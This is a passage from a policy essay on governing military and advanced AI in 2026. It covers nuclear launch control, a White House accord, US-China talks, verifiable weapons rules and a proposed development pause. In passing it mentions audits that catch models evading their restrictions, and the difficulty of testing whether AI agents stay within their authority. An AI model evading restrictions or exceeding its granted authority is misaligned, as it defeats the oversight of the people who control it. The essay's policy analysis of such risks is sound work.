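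In the fiscal 2025 act, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. This declaration has more weight than a summit statement because a president cannot repeal it alone. But Congress attached no penalty and did not expressly forbid building an automated launch system. A 2023 bill to bar federal money for launches without meaningful human control did not pass. Senator Schiff's 2026 bill would create a prohibition.

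The General Assembly's 2025 resolution called on nuclear-armed states to keep human control over command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it, although both have said that humans will make launch decisions. Their votes suggest that they would resist turning these national promises into an international rule, but don't prove that they want to automate launch decisions.

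The limit has lasted because states give up little by observing it. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, their leaders want to keep the launch decision for themselves, and a state that avoids an accidental launch benefits even if its rivals do not take the same precautions. Few of those conditions hold for drones or planning software. A binding version of the limit would be easy to write, but foreign inspectors could hardly verify compliance because no nuclear power would let them examine its launch systems.

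### The White House accord and the talks with China

The two main initiatives on advanced AI in September 2026 were largely about safety at the companies that build it. Six American firms signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. They promised "four layers of controls and audits" to ensure that models behave as intended, including internal evaluations, outside audits and board reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that cyberattacks are among the main risks the accord addresses.

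Neither outlet reported any limit on military use. The promised audits could still help armed forces by finding models that evade their restrictions in a company's laboratory, since those models might do the same on a military network. But the signatories' promises are voluntary, the accord appears to have no legal force, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI.

The task force that followed could lead to binding rules. Hegseth is a member, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, is a vice chair. The task force has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards for advanced models. Its charter reportedly proposes examining whether AI laboratories should have a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). Such a duty would be a binding rule on the development of advanced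 AI, which the CCW instrument would not cover. The reported areas of study include finance, energy, transport and water, but no outlet mentioned weapons or military command.

The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help prevent escalation if officials used it to explain that a system had malfunctioned. But the two governments announced no limits on either country's military AI, and they have not said whether the channel covers military incidents.

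The Pentagon's position makes such limits unlikely soon. Hours before Xi arrived in the United States, Cameron Stanley, a senior official responsible for the Department's AI, rejected calls for a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament", according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He said that up to two million people a week now used GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for commercial AI models. Before the platform, only about 80,000 people in the Department had used AI. His objection is fair against a slowdown by the United States alone, but it does not apply to an agreement that also binds China, provided each side can tell whether the other is complying.

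### Which risks can become rules?

A prohibition is easiest to check when an inspector can tell from a system's design or records whether someone has broken it. A ban on nuclear launch without human action meets this test, at least for a country's own inspectors. So do a ban on weapons that change their own mission parameters and a cap on how many times a weapon may fire before a person reviews the situation. These rules would address part of the risk of loss of control and part of the risk of escalation.

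The ICRC's proposal to restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, is similarly concrete. A tank remains a military object, whereas a bus that carries soldiers in the morning may be full of commuters when the weapon strikes in the afternoon. Inspectors could compare a weapon's stored target profiles with a list of permitted objects, but they would have to repeat the check after each software update.

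Other risks need rules that can change. Nobody can write a permanent test for whether an AI agent will stay within its authority, because each new model may fail in a different way. If suppliers released a new model every three months, armed forces would see 20 in the five years between CCW Review Conferences. Decision-support systems have the same problem. A standing body could set and revise the tests that an agent must pass before it can access a military network, or the share of planted errors that a targeting cell must catch.

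Such bodies exist in other fields. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, lets its parties tighten the limits on chemicals they already control. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing parties can bind everyone without new ratification. The great powers would be very unlikely to give other states that much authority over their weapons, and the CCW's consensus rule lets them refuse. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reported that António Guterres had asked for a first binding instrument by the end of 2026, but the CCW's parties have not met even that request.

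A national body is more realistic. The AI Futures Steering Committee has a suitable subject but will close at the end of 2027, just as the first assessments of major systems fall due. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that Congress could write detailed rules for autonomous weapons that expire after one or two years, which would force it to revise them. But a divided Congress might let the rules lapse without replacing them.

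No one has yet found a workable way to restrain AI competition by law. On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to pause the development of advanced AI until safeguards are in place, and he has called for an international agreement to do the same. A pause would address the race directly, but one country's statute cannot bind its rivals. The parties to an international agreement would have to agree on which models count as advanced and find a way to detect secret training.

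The gradual transfer of authority could be easier to regulate than it looks. A legislature could require military headquarters to practice regularly without targeting software, and inspectors could easily check whether each one had done so. No current proposal for a treaty or statute includes such a rule, perhaps because it would impose a regular burden to prevent a loss too gradual to notice from one year to the next.

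Of the long-term risks, concentration of power is the furthest from being written into law. Constitutions and statutes already restrict who may order troops onto the streets, but they rely in part on soldiers being able to refuse an unlawful order. A law could partly replace that safeguard by requiring, say, five officers from separate commands to consent before anyone used armed unmanned systems inside the country. This would work only if no single leader could appoint all five, and a government that intended to misuse the systems would have good reason to repeal the law first.
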